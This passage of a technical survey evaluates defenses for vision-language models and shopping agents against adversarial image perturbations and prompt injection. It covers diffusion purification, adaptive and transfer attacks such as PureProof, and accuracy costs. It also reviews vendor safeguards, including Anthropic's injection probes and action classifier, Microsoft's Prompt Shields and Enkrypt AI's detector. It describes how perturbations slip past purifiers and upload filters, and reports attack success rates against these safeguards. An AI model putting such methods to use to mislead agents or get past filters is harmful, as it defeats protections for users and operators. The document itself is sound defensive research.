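All of these tests used classifiers, and most assumed that the attacker had the weights of both the classifier and the purifier. In *PureProof*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked VLMs without access to the VLM or the purifier. Their method adds a random amount of noise to the image and uses a public diffusion model to predict the clean picture in a single step. It then moves that prediction toward a target picture in the embedding spaces of several CLIP encoders. It also adds new noise to the prediction several times and averages the results, so that the attack doesn't depend on one random draw of noise.

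The attack in *PureProof* doesn't run the whole purifier, so each step took about 1.8 seconds, compared with 45 seconds for an attack through the full chain, according to PaperNotes' summary. The table gives the results that PaperNotes lists for images purified with DiffPure, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. A judge model counted an attack as fully successful if the VLM's description matched the target text, and as at least partly successful if it misled the VLM.

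| VLM | PureProof, full success | PureProof, at least partial | Adapted DiffHammer, at least partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12.3% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 17.8% | 78.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6% | 85.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 13.3% | 77.5% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5 | 11.0% | 77.0% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.0% | 73.0% | 37.0% |

Purification therefore still prevented the exact description the attacker wanted in more than 80% of cases. Attacks that didn't account for purification never fully succeeded. But with PureProof, the VLM's description was usually at least partly wrong, which could be enough to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter. In one example, GPT-5 described a purified picture of a chameleon on a leaf as a bathroom sink area.

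The attackers' success doesn't seem to have depended on using the same diffusion model as the defense. They used the same public model as DiffPure, but Cao and colleagues also tested LM, a purifier that uses a different diffusion model, and full success on the four open VLMs was higher against LM, at 18.6% to 25.6%.

The noise level is a more serious limitation, because DiffPure ran at 0.15 and the attackers optimized their images for levels up to 0.15. An operator using 0.2 or 0.3 would probably face a weaker attack, unless the attackers also raised their range. PureProof also targets descriptions, so it doesn't show whether an attacker without the weights could make an agent click on a chosen product despite a purifier.

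### Adaptive attacks on the shopping agent

The best evidence on an agent's actions comes from AgenticPure, the shopping-page test by Lin and colleagues. They optimized product photos through each purifier, using exact gradients and checkpointing. This optimization takes much less computation for a purifier with four denoising steps than for one with 200. For every page, they produced one perturbation that could change each pixel freely and one smooth perturbation. The agent's score on a page was its worst result against these two and the earlier gray-box photo, measured on fresh random draws.

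The table gives robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 64/255, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The second purifier differs from the first only in using a noise level of 0.3 instead of 0.2 outside the mask.

| Purifier | Pages | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Gray-box attackers | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | 60 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) |
| Four steps, more noise | 60 | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) |
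| Fixed level of 0.2, two steps | 60 | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) |
| SSNI | 20 | 2.5 | 45.0% | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 1.0 | 25.0% | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) |

The four-step purifier lost 30 points once attackers knew about it. It still did far better than JPEG compression and random noise, which kept 8.3% and 12.1% under the same kind of attack. The version of the purifier with more noise lost only 8.4 points, so an operator might reasonably accept its greater loss of accuracy on clean images.

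All of these figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower them. Lin and colleagues ran two checks to see how much their attack could be improved.

For the first check, they extended the attack on 20 pages from 60 steps to 180 and added a restart with another method. The fixed-level purifier's accuracy fell by 15 points, from 95% to 80%, so the 50.8% in the table would probably be lower after a longer attack. The four-step purifier's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, but before the extra steps it was 97.5% on these 20 pages, far above the 57.5% on all 60. The check probably covered easier pages, or only one of the perturbations that count toward the main score, so it provides little evidence on whether more steps would make the strongest attack more effective.

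The second check varied the perturbation budget on ten pages:

| Perturbation budget | Four-step purifier | Fixed level of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 16/255 | 70% | 80% |
| 24/255 | 75% | 75% |
| 128/255 | 30% | 35% |

The largest budget, 128/255, made the attack much stronger, as expected. But a change that large is enough to hide most of the original product and draw another in its place, so an effective attack should succeed almost every time. The agent was still right on about a third of the pages, so the attack very likely missed perturbations that would have worked.

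Neither check included the version with more noise, which has the best result. More noise also makes the gradient less reliable, and the attackers averaged it over only two draws per step, so some of that version's 23-point lead over the ordinary four-step purifier may reflect a weaker attack. Using eight draws instead of two made little difference to the other two purifiers, which is mildly encouraging.

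The purifier's training data may limit its protection. Du and colleagues trained one diffusion model on pictures of food and another on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then used each to defend a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's robust accuracy was 7.7% with the food model and 37.9% with the mixed one. AgenticPure was tested on photos that matched its purifier's training data, so its robustness may not carry over to agents that read software screenshots or scanned forms.

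### A checklist for claimed robustness

Anyone judging a purifier's claimed robust accuracy can go through the following points:

1. The attacker's gradient should pass through every denoising step and any guidance. On a short version of the purifier that fits in memory, it should match the gradient from ordinary software almost exactly. A result based only on BPDA or the adjoint method says very little.
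2. The attack should average over enough random draws that doubling the number no longer helps. Lee and Kim used 20 per step, and Kassis and colleagues used up to 128. *ADBM* (2024), which also found earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient, likewise recommends many draws and many attack steps.
3. The attack should pass the longer-attack and larger-budget checks, run on the version of the purifier that the developers recommend.
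4. The tester should save the finished images and score them on fresh draws, at least several dozen per image.
5. The report should give the average over runs, the result when any of N runs may fail, and the result of a vote if the product will use one. N should match the number of attempts that a real attacker would get.
6. At least one attack should make smooth changes limited by visibility instead of by a pixel budget.
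7. A simple transformation with the same clean accuracy loss should face an equally strong adaptive attack. Otherwise, the comparison doesn't show whether the diffusion model is worth its extra computation.
8. The noise level, number of steps, image type and VLM should match the planned product.
9. If the VLM is closed, the tester should also run a transfer attack designed to survive purification, such as PureProof, with noise levels at least as high as the purifier's.

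## Measuring what a defense costs on ordinary images

Very few of the images an assistant reads contain an attack, so even a small loss of clean accuracy can cause more wrong answers than attackers do. Detectors lower clean accuracy through false alarms, while transformations and purifiers lower it by removing detail. Strong random noise, for example, lowered the performance of Han and colleagues' shopping agents by 41.5 points. The effect of losing detail depends on what the assistant has to read.

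A tester measures the loss by asking the same questions about the same images with and without the defense:

clean accuracy loss = (b − c) / n,

where n is the number of questions, b the number that the model answers correctly only without the defense, and c the number that it answers correctly only with it. Altering an image sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one by luck, so c is rarely zero. A small test can even show a negative loss.

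### Objects and text

Developers have tested purifiers mostly on photographs of single objects. The object fills much of the picture and many details help identify it, so a dog is still recognizable if a purifier redraws its fur slightly wrong. But if a purifier redraws a 9 in a price as a 3, the price is wrong and nothing else in the picture shows the correct digit.

Noise also hides small print more easily. A 3 and an 8 may differ by only four pixels, and averaging over four pixels only halves the noise. At a noise level of 0.2, that leaves noise of about 46 brightness steps, which is about the difference between light gray text and a white page.

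Fu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on both kinds of task. The CLIP image classifier did the first two tasks in the table, and LLaVA-1.5-7B did the others.

| Task | No defense | JPEG-DL | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a photograph | 83.3% | 83.9% | 83.6% | 82.6% |
| Name the object in a drawing, sculpture or other rendition | 87.9% | 87.8% | 81.0% | 87.2% |
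| Answer general questions about photographs (VQAv2) | 74.5% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Answer questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) | 37.1% | 34.6% | 20.9% | 28.3% |

The first row shows no loss of accuracy from DiffPure, but on TextVQA it lowered accuracy from 37.1% to 20.9%, a relative drop of 44%. DiffPure erased so much text that JPEG-DL, a far simpler defense, did better even on images attacked at 2/255, scoring 27.2% to DiffPure's 22.0%. At 4/255, the two were about equal. The attackers did not know the defense in either case.

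Zhang, Ma and colleagues, who developed Gradient Token Masking, ran DiffPure on MM-Vet and found that scores dropped most on questions that require reading. One image shows two wines priced at $139.99 and $109.99, and the question asks for the total. Without a defense, the model correctly answered $249.98. After purification, it answered $233.98, with no sign that anything was wrong. Another image is a drawing guide whose fourth step is the nose. After purification, the model said only that the fourth step was to "draw a picture".

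Image compression provides further evidence that diffusion models preserve scenes better than text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested nine VLMs on images from eleven compression methods, three of which use a diffusion model to fill in detail missing from the compressed file. With one of these, StableCodec, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost an average of 4.8 points on questions about scenes but 662 of a possible 1,000 on OCRBench, a test of reading. With JPEG, it lost 13.3 points on scenes and 335 on OCRBench. The compression was much heavier than a defense would use, and the methods produced files of different sizes, so the exact figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a purifier would lose. But all three diffusion methods caused small losses on scenes and very large ones on text.

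### Shrinking the image or purifying it in tiles

Some of the damage to text happens before the purifier adds any noise, because purifiers usually shrink the input to the 256×256 pixels their diffusion model expects. On a 960×540-pixel shopping page, this reduces a product photo from 176×176 pixels to about 47×83, and letters from 12 pixels high to less than 6.

In the AgenticPure tests, Lin and colleagues compared this with purifying the full-size image in overlapping 256×256 tiles, using the four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer with Qwen3-VL-8B. The table gives losses in clean accuracy, in points, with 95% intervals in parentheses.

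| Purifier | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Shopping pages |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, shrunk to 256×256 | 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0) | 16.5 (11.3 to 22.0) |
| Four steps, in tiles | 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) |
| SSNI, in tiles | 2.8 (0.4 to 5.5) | 2.5 (0.0 to 5.5) |
| DiffCAP, in tiles | −0.8 (−3.1 to 1.5) | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) |

On 1,000 new TextVQA questions, the loss was 41.5 points with shrinking and 5.9 with tiles. The agent's robust accuracy on attacked shopping pages was also lower with shrinking, at 79.2% compared with 87.5% with tiles.

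The arrangement of the tiles mattered less. With different amounts of overlap and blending, the loss on TextVQA ranged from 3.1 to 7.5 points. Overlapping the tiles by half lowered robust accuracy to 74.2%, so more overlap is not necessarily better.

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, a study of ordinary image damage by Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), also suggests that low resolution is especially harmful to reading. In a pilot with six models and 100 questions about images containing text, they applied 18 kinds of damage, each adjusted to produce the same visible difference as measured by LPIPS. The models lost an average of 46% of their accuracy with pixelation, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again, and 12% with random noise.

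On TextVQA, the loss with tiles was much larger for Qwen2.5-VL-7B than for Qwen3-VL. Shrinking lowered the Qwen2.5-VL score by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than the four-step purifier did in tiles, so the loss with tiles must have been about 26.5 points, compared with 4.0 on Qwen3-VL. Lin and colleagues say that their findings on resolution hold for both models. That is true of the advantage of tiles over shrinking, but an operator who expected a loss of about 4 points on Qwen2.5-VL would greatly underestimate it. On shopping pages, the loss with tiles was similar for the two models (2.5 and 3.0 points).

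SSNI and DiffCAP lost little text on either model, mainly because they add less noise. For the same reason, they protected the shopping agent poorly against large perturbations.

### Voting over copies, and how long it takes

The loss of 4.0 points on TextVQA also depends on voting. Lin and colleagues had the model answer each question from 20 purified copies of the image and took the most common answer. The purifier draws new noise for each copy, so a letter that comes out wrong in one may come out right in another. With a single copy, the average loss was 10.8 points, so voting recovered almost 7 points.

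The 200-step version of the purifier did no better on text than the four-step version. With a single purified copy, it lowered the score by 11.4 points, and the difference between the two versions was well within the margin of error. It was also much slower. Purifying one copy of a shopping page took 45.57 seconds with 200 steps and 1.05 seconds with four. On TextVQA, one copy took 63.70 seconds with 200 steps and 1.41 seconds with four.

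The next table multiplies the time per copy by the number of copies the defense combines for each decision. On shopping pages, Divide-and-Conquer averages the model's scores for each product over four copies, while SSNI and DiffCAP take a vote.

| Purifier | Images | Copies | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Purification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | Shopping pages | 4 | 3.0 | 4.2 s |
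| 200 steps | Shopping pages | 4 | 3.0 | 182 s |
| SSNI | Shopping pages | 10 | 2.5 | 124 s |
| DiffCAP | Shopping pages | 8 | 1.0 | 4.6 s |
| Four steps | TextVQA | 1 | 10.8 | 1.4 s |
| Four steps | TextVQA | 20 | 4.0 | 28 s |
| 200 steps | TextVQA | 1 | 11.4 | 64 s |

The 200-step purifier takes three minutes per page, which is too slow for an agent that a person is waiting for. SSNI is nearly as slow, although it removes the noise in only two steps. DiffCAP uses the same two-step procedure and takes 0.57 seconds per copy, so SSNI must spend most of its 12.35 seconds estimating the noise level.

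These times apply when one graphics card purifies the copies one after another. The steps for each copy have to run in order, but the copies don't depend on each other, so an operator can process them in a batch. With 20 cards, all 20 copies of a TextVQA image could be ready in about 1.4 seconds, though the operator would still pay for 28 seconds of computation across the 20 cards.

Batching on a single card saves computation only if the card would otherwise be partly idle. Lin and colleagues give no times for batches of copies, but they do give times for one page at two sizes. Purifying the page shrunk to one 256×256 image took 0.29 seconds, while purifying the full page, which needs about 15 tiles, took 1.05 seconds. About 15 times as many pixels took less than four times as long. Part of the 0.29 seconds is probably fixed overhead, and 15 tiles may already keep the card busy, so batching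 several full pages would save less.

Processing a million pages a day at 4.2 seconds each would occupy about 49 graphics cards around the clock, and the 200-step purifier would need about 2,100. In Fu and colleagues' tests, which processed one image at a time, JPEG-DL took 0.01 seconds on an ordinary processor, while DiffCAP took 1.1 seconds and DiffPure took 2.3 on a graphics card. Memory is less of a problem, since adding DiffPure raised Qwen2-VL's memory use from 15.7 to 18.3 GiB in Zhang, Ma and colleagues' test.

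The VLM also has to read every copy, so a vote over 20 copies requires 20 answers to one question. Voting works for a product number or a few words from a sign. It is much harder for a chat assistant that writes paragraphs, since the answers will be worded differently. Such an assistant may have to use a single copy and lose about 11 points on text.

### Where the accuracy is lost

Lin and colleagues found that purifying only part of each image to limit the loss of accuracy doesn't work, because the agent's decision, the attack and the damage from purification all depend on the same small part of the image.

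On the shopping pages, blanking out the requested product's photo reduced the undefended agent's accuracy to 21.0%, about what guessing among five products would give. Blanking out another product's photo left accuracy at 93.5%. The agent evidently identifies the requested product from its own photo rather than by ruling out the others.

On TextVQA, the attacker needs the same pixels the model reads. Lin and colleagues confined an 8/255 attack to the strokes of the letters, and it changed the answer on 25 of 50 images. On 21 of those images, they also attacked an area of equal size without text. The attack succeeded on about 43% of these when it changed the strokes and on 5% when it changed the other area.

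Purification reduces accuracy mainly by altering product photos and tiles with text. Purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything except the photos reduced it by 0.8 points, which could be chance. On TextVQA, purifying only the tiles with text reduced accuracy 1.13 times as much as purifying all tiles, and purifying only the other tiles caused no measurable loss.

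Leaving the background unpurified therefore saves time but does not reduce the loss of accuracy. Each product photo fits into one tile, so an operator who knows where the photos are could purify five tiles per page instead of about 15. Skipping the photos or letters would reduce the loss, but it would also leave the attack in place.

The shopping result partly reflects the test's design. Each product card shows a photo, a number, a price and a rating but no product name, so the agent must choose from those alone. A real shop also lists names and descriptions, which an agent could use when a photo is unclear. Purification might then harm the agent's choices less by degrading photos and more by causing it to misread text.

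Tests of clean accuracy should include questions about the small details that users depend on, because questions about the general subject of a screenshot would miss most of the loss.

### Comparing defenses at the same clean accuracy loss

Lin and colleagues compared purifiers with simple transformations at what they call "matched clean cost", so that no defense looked better just because it altered the image more. For each purifier, they chose the setting of each transformation that reduced accuracy on clean images the most without exceeding the purifier's own reduction.

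The rule can select a poor setting because measured losses don't always rise with the strength of a defense. JPEG lost 3.5 points at quality 90, 4.0 at quality 75 and 3.0 at quality 60. Heavier compression is unlikely to preserve more information, so the differences are probably due to chance. For a purifier that lost 4.0 points, the rule would select JPEG at quality 75, which had 30.0% robust accuracy, even though quality 60 lost less and had 40.0%.

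It is safer to compare a purifier with the most robust simple transformation that loses no more clean accuracy than the purifier does. Plain purification at a fixed noise level of 0.2 lost 4.0 points and kept 85.0%. The matching transformation is random noise with a standard deviation of 24/255, which also lost 4.0 points but kept 48.3%. The purifier still leads by almost 37 points, so its advantage on these pages doesn't depend on the matching rule.

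### Choosing a defense for a shopping agent

Suppose an operator is choosing among four of the settings Lin and colleagues tested. The losses come from 200 unattacked pages, and the robust accuracy from 60 pages attacked at 64/255 by attackers who did not know the defense. Parentheses show 95% intervals.

| Defense | Clean accuracy loss (points) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 (1.0–5.5) | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) |
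| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 (3.0–12.5) | 68.3% (56.7–80.0) |
| Fixed noise level 0.2 | 4.0 (1.0–7.5) | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) |
| Fixed noise level 0.4 | 15.5 (10.0–21.0) | 81.7% (71.7–91.7) |

Noise level 0.4 is easy to reject because it loses almost four times as much clean accuracy as level 0.2 and its robust accuracy is no higher. The intervals for the two clean-accuracy losses don't overlap.

JPEG at quality 10 also did worse than level 0.2 on both measures, but the evidence is weaker. The intervals for clean accuracy loss overlap heavily, so the two defenses may reduce clean accuracy by about the same amount. The intervals for robust accuracy overlap slightly, between 75.0% and 80.0%. Because every defense was tested on the same pages, a page-by-page comparison would be more precise than these separate intervals, but Lin and colleagues don't report one for this pair. Level 0.2 is still the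 better choice unless the operator lacks the computing power for it.

The remaining options are JPEG at quality 60 and the purifier at level 0.2. The purifier loses about one more point of clean accuracy than JPEG but adds 45 points of robust accuracy. It was also more robust on new pages, where it lost 2.0 points of clean accuracy and kept 79.5% robust accuracy, while JPEG lost 1.0 point and kept 44.0%.

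Whether to purify at all depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. Let C be the clean accuracy loss, G the gain in robust accuracy, and w the harm of a successful attack relative to an ordinary mistake. Purification pays when the share of attacked pages exceeds

p = C / (C + w · G).

Without a defense, the attacks succeeded on 43 of the 60 pages, leaving robust accuracy at 28.3% at most. Purification at level 0.2 therefore raises accuracy on attacked pages by about 56.7 points and lowers it on ordinary pages by 4.0. If a successful attack is no worse than an ordinary mistake, purification is worthwhile only when more than 6.6% of pages are under attack. If an attack is ten times as bad, for instance because a mistaken purchase is easy to return and a fraudulent one is not, the threshold falls to 0.7%.

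By this calculation, JPEG at quality 60 is never the best choice. When attacks are rare enough for its smaller loss to matter, using no defense is better. An operator who can't run a diffusion model might consider quality 10, which becomes better than no defense once about 1.8% of pages are attacked, if successful attacks are ten times as bad.

Attackers who knew the defense lowered robust accuracy to 50.8% at level 0.2 and to 8.3% for JPEG at quality 60. At level 0.2, this reduces the defense's gain to roughly 22.5 points and raises the threshold from 0.7% to about 1.7%. Lin and colleagues did not run this attack on JPEG at quality 10 or on level 0.4.

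An operator who expects informed attackers should also consider the four-step purifier with more noise, which is not one of these four settings. It lost 5.3 points on ordinary images but kept 80.8% robust accuracy against such attackers. A fixed noise level is simpler because it needs no mask, and it should be faster because it takes two denoising steps per copy instead of four.

### Documents, charts, medical images and other languages

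The figures for the shopping agent do not apply to an assistant that reads invoices or X-rays. TextVQA consists of photographs that happen to contain writing, such as on signs and packaging, and the shopping pages are simulations with large product photos. No one appears to have published measurements of how much a diffusion purifier reduces performance on unperturbed full-page documents, charts, medical images or text in languages other than English.

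For charts, the closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested 18 systems on 812 questions using images damaged in five ways, including blur and color shifts. They did not test purifiers or JPEG. Under the condition that harmed each system most, the systems kept an average of 82.6% of their clean accuracy on a set of documents, receipts, screenshots and similar images, and 67.6% on charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

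Moving the color channels apart by a few pixels especially hurt accuracy on the charts and diagrams, and several models lost more than 40% of their accuracy at the strongest setting. Reading a chart often requires matching a thin colored line to a legend, so small errors in color or position can change the answer. JPEG compression might cause similar errors because it usually halves the color resolution, and a purifier might because it redraws thin lines. Operators should therefore expect larger losses on charts than on ordinary photographs until tests show otherwise.

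Cheng and colleagues include 105 questions about Chinese advertisements and documents, but pool the results with the English ones. Chinese characters have more strokes in the same space than Latin letters do, so a purifier that blurs small English print would probably damage Chinese print at least as much.

Fu and colleagues mention medical and satellite images only as data on which an operator could recalibrate DiffCAP. A diffusion model trained on everyday photographs has learned from few if any medical scans, so it could smooth away a faint abnormality or add a false one. Operators should test such a purifier on scans before using it with a medical assistant.

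The loss also depends on the model, even for JPEG. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers did not change when the compression stayed below a threshold measured for each model. Heavy compression changed an average of 16% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers across 12 kinds of question.

Operators can measure the loss on their own images fairly easily because they don't need an attack, but they need more images than most papers used. With 200 shopping pages, the loss for the four-step purifier was uncertain by about 3.4 points either way. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so narrowing it to one point would take about 2,300 pages. People would only have to grade the answers that differ with and without the defense, since the rest can't affect the result. On those 200 shopping pages, the correctness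 of the answer changed in roughly 6% of cases.

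## What deployed assistants are known to use

Developers who build on a vendor's assistant need to know what the vendor already does to images, and they have to piece this together from its documentation and outside tests. Anthropic, Microsoft and Enkrypt AI, a company that sells guardrails, all describe scanners for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in content an assistant reads. In these descriptions, none of the three companies mentions adversarial perturbations or presents resizing, JPEG compression or diffusion purification as a defense. They may use such defenses without disclosing them.

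### How Claude in Chrome screens web content

Anthropic gives the most detail. Its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, lets a Claude model read pages, click links and fill in forms. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes the following process:

1. Claude uses a tool, for example to open an email, and receives the content as a "tool result".
2. Probes, which are classifiers that Anthropic trains to recognize prompt injections, scan the result.
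3. If a probe finds a likely attack, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user before acting.
4. When Claude proposes an action, another classifier compares it with the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match.

The model still receives the suspicious content, along with a warning. This makes sense for a written instruction, which the model can read and ignore, but it is less promising for a perturbed photo, because the model may not be able to tell which part of its interpretation of the image is false.

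Anthropic collects attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and real-world monitoring. When a new attack succeeds, the company adds it to a library that it uses to train later models and safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say whether the library contains adversarial perturbations, so it is unclear whether the probes have been trained to recognize them.

The probes probably process images. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* explains that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and that classifiers scan all untrusted content entering the model's context. But Anthropic doesn't explain how the probes examine a screenshot. A probe that reads only the text in a screenshot would miss a perturbed photo of a backpack. One that reads the model's internal activations, like the hidden-state detectors described earlier, might detect the perturbation, but only if it leaves traces similar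 to those of the attacks the probe was trained on.

### What "manipulated images" means

Anthropic said in a November 2025 post that its classifiers look for adversarial commands in several forms, including hidden text, "manipulated images" and deceptive interface elements. Anthropic doesn't define "manipulated images" or say whether the phrase covers adversarially perturbed images.

This probably means a picture with a written command in it, since the classifiers look for commands and the post's example of an attack is an email with instructions in white text that the user can't see. It's unclear from the post whether the writing in an image has to be visible to people. It could be legible, too faint to notice, or readable only after the system shrinks the picture, as in image-scaling attacks.

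A looser reading of the phrase would include Bailey and colleagues' hijacking images, since the perturbation works like a command to print a certain sentence. The phrase fits WebMirage and PRAC less easily, because their altered photos contain no command that a person could write down. The post is therefore good evidence that Anthropic scans images for injected instructions, but very weak evidence that it detects perturbations.

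### Microsoft's Prompt Shields

Prompt Shields is a service for developers who build on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's guide to the Foundry platform, the service detects user prompt attacks, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules, and document attacks, in which someone else hides instructions in an email, web page or other document. It can scan user input and the output of the assistant's tools, and developers choose whether it blocks attacks or only records them.

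All of Microsoft's examples are text, including role-play, invented conversations, ciphers and a document containing instructions for the assistant to publish a false security notice. The limitations listed in Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* are also those of a text classifier. Microsoft trained and tested the models on eight languages and sets a maximum text length, but lists no image formats or sizes.

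Prompt Shields therefore doesn't appear to cover image pixels. A developer could extract the text from a screenshot and have Prompt Shields scan it, which might catch a written instruction. This wouldn't work against a perturbation, because there would be no suspicious text to extract. Microsoft warns that the service can miss attacks and flag legitimate prompts, and it advises developers to add other checks. Neither guide gives detection or false positive rates.

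An optional feature called spotlighting, which is off by default, converts a document's text to base-64, a way of writing data using 64 ordinary characters. This is meant to make the model treat the text as less trustworthy than the user's request. Converting an image file this way would not remove an adversarial perturbation, because base-64, unlike JPEG compression, leaves every pixel value unchanged. Spotlighting also makes documents longer, which partly offsets its benefit and can push large ones past the model's input limit.

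### A guardrail seller's image detector

Enkrypt AI's *Detect Image*, a reference page for programmers, describes a detector that takes an image with accompanying text and runs up to five checks, for toxic content, sexual content, personal data, violations of a policy the customer writes, and an "injection attack".

Enkrypt AI doesn't say on its reference page what counts as an injection attack, how the detector works or how well it performed in tests. Its one example of an unsafe image contains a name and a telephone number. Companies don't normally publish test results on reference pages, so their absence is only weak evidence that Enkrypt AI has none.

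A more practical problem is that the service returns only 1 or 0 for each check, depending on whether it finds something. Without a score, a customer can't move the threshold to get fewer false alarms. The customer can still measure the false alarm rate by sending ordinary images, and the detection rate by sending images perturbed on several open models.

The table summarizes what the three companies document about these products. "Not mentioned" doesn't mean that a defense is absent.

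| Product | Scans for injected instructions | Scans images | Transforms images as a defense | Detects perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes, "manipulated images" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Enkrypt AI Detect Image | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### The 0% result for Claude Opus 5

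Anthropic publishes unusually detailed attack rates in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The card for Claude Opus 5 describes 129 browser scenarios containing attacks by professional red-teamers, people hired to find weaknesses. The model encountered each attack in a screenshot or in a page's content, and software checked whether the model did what the attacker wanted. The attacker had ten attempts per scenario.

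Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios. None succeeded with auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that checks actions.

Anthropic used a similar test with 110 scenarios in its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning turned on.

| Model | Scenarios | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
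|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 129 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 129 | 29.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 129 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 110 | 6.04% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 110 | 2.64% | 0% |

Auto mode stops these attacks. The result for Opus 4.8 is the most impressive because the same safeguards had to stop far more attacks than they did for Opus 5.

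Anthropic doesn't mention optimized perturbations in either card's section on prompt injection. It defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in what an agent reads, and its examples are emails with hidden text. A screenshot in these tests could have shown a written instruction without any perturbation. Anthropic doesn't list the scenarios, so one could have included a perturbed image, but nothing suggests that any did. The 0% result is for injected instructions, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the risk from perturbed images.

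Even for injected instructions, the true success rate could be above zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, it could be as high as 2.3% even though none succeeded. The red-teamers also may not have practiced against the defense. For the 110-scenario version, Anthropic says it applied attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 to newer models. In the terms used for perturbations, these were transfer attacks by people who had not adapted to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards.

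When Anthropic's separate classifiers for cybersecurity or biology block a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model may answer instead. This happened in about 16% of the browser attempts, and those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks without safeguards. Anyone testing perturbed images on a product that switches models this way should record which model read each image.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The model's system card covers prompt injection, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card.

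### How much the rates depend on the attack

Anthropic's safeguards were much less effective in a later test with stronger attacks. In November 2025, its new safeguards lowered an automated attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, a reduction of about four-fifths. The company later tested the same model on stronger attacks by professionals. These succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the best ones available in November 2025, a reduction of about one-twentieth. The two tests also differed in other ways, such as whether the model used extended reasoning.

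The security firm Gray Swan built an automated attacker called Shade, then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, the original succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger version in 90.93%. With probes, the rates fell to 0.39% and 18.21%. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker more capable than those it expects in practice, because Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each.

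None of these attacks used a perturbed image. An optimized perturbation probably differs more from the probes' training examples than a newly worded instruction does, so an operator has little reason to expect the probes to catch one unless Anthropic has trained them to.

The Fable 5.1 card also includes a comparison more directly relevant to images. Gray Swan ran the original Shade attacker on coding tasks, where injected instructions arrive mostly as text, and on computer-use tasks, where the model works from the screen.

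| Model | Coding, no probes | Coding, probes | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 2.50% | 1.93% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, no extended reasoning | 3.61% | 0.42% | 3.57% | 3.29% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Sonnet 5, no extended reasoning | 0.15% | 0.20% | 4.86% | 1.04% |

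In most rows, the probes stopped a much larger share of the successful attacks in coding than in computer use. They may be better at detecting an instruction in text than in a screenshot. The evidence is thin, because the computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, some of the rates were already close to zero, and Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning shows the opposite pattern. Still, operators of assistants that work from screenshots shouldn't assume that probes will help as much as they do with text.

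Results from one product may not apply to another. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes a small outside test that got past auto mode in Anthropic's coding tool in up to 80% of attempts, while a company hired by Anthropic reported a rate of 0.00%.

### Outside tests of OpenAI, Google and Meta models

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark allows a rough comparison between vendors. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several model developers, using attacks from public competitions. In the version that Anthropic reported with Opus 5, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% to 43.9% against three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In a later version with more scenarios and attacks, the rates were 1.0% for Fable 5.1,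 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most other vendors' models had rates between 24% and 53%.

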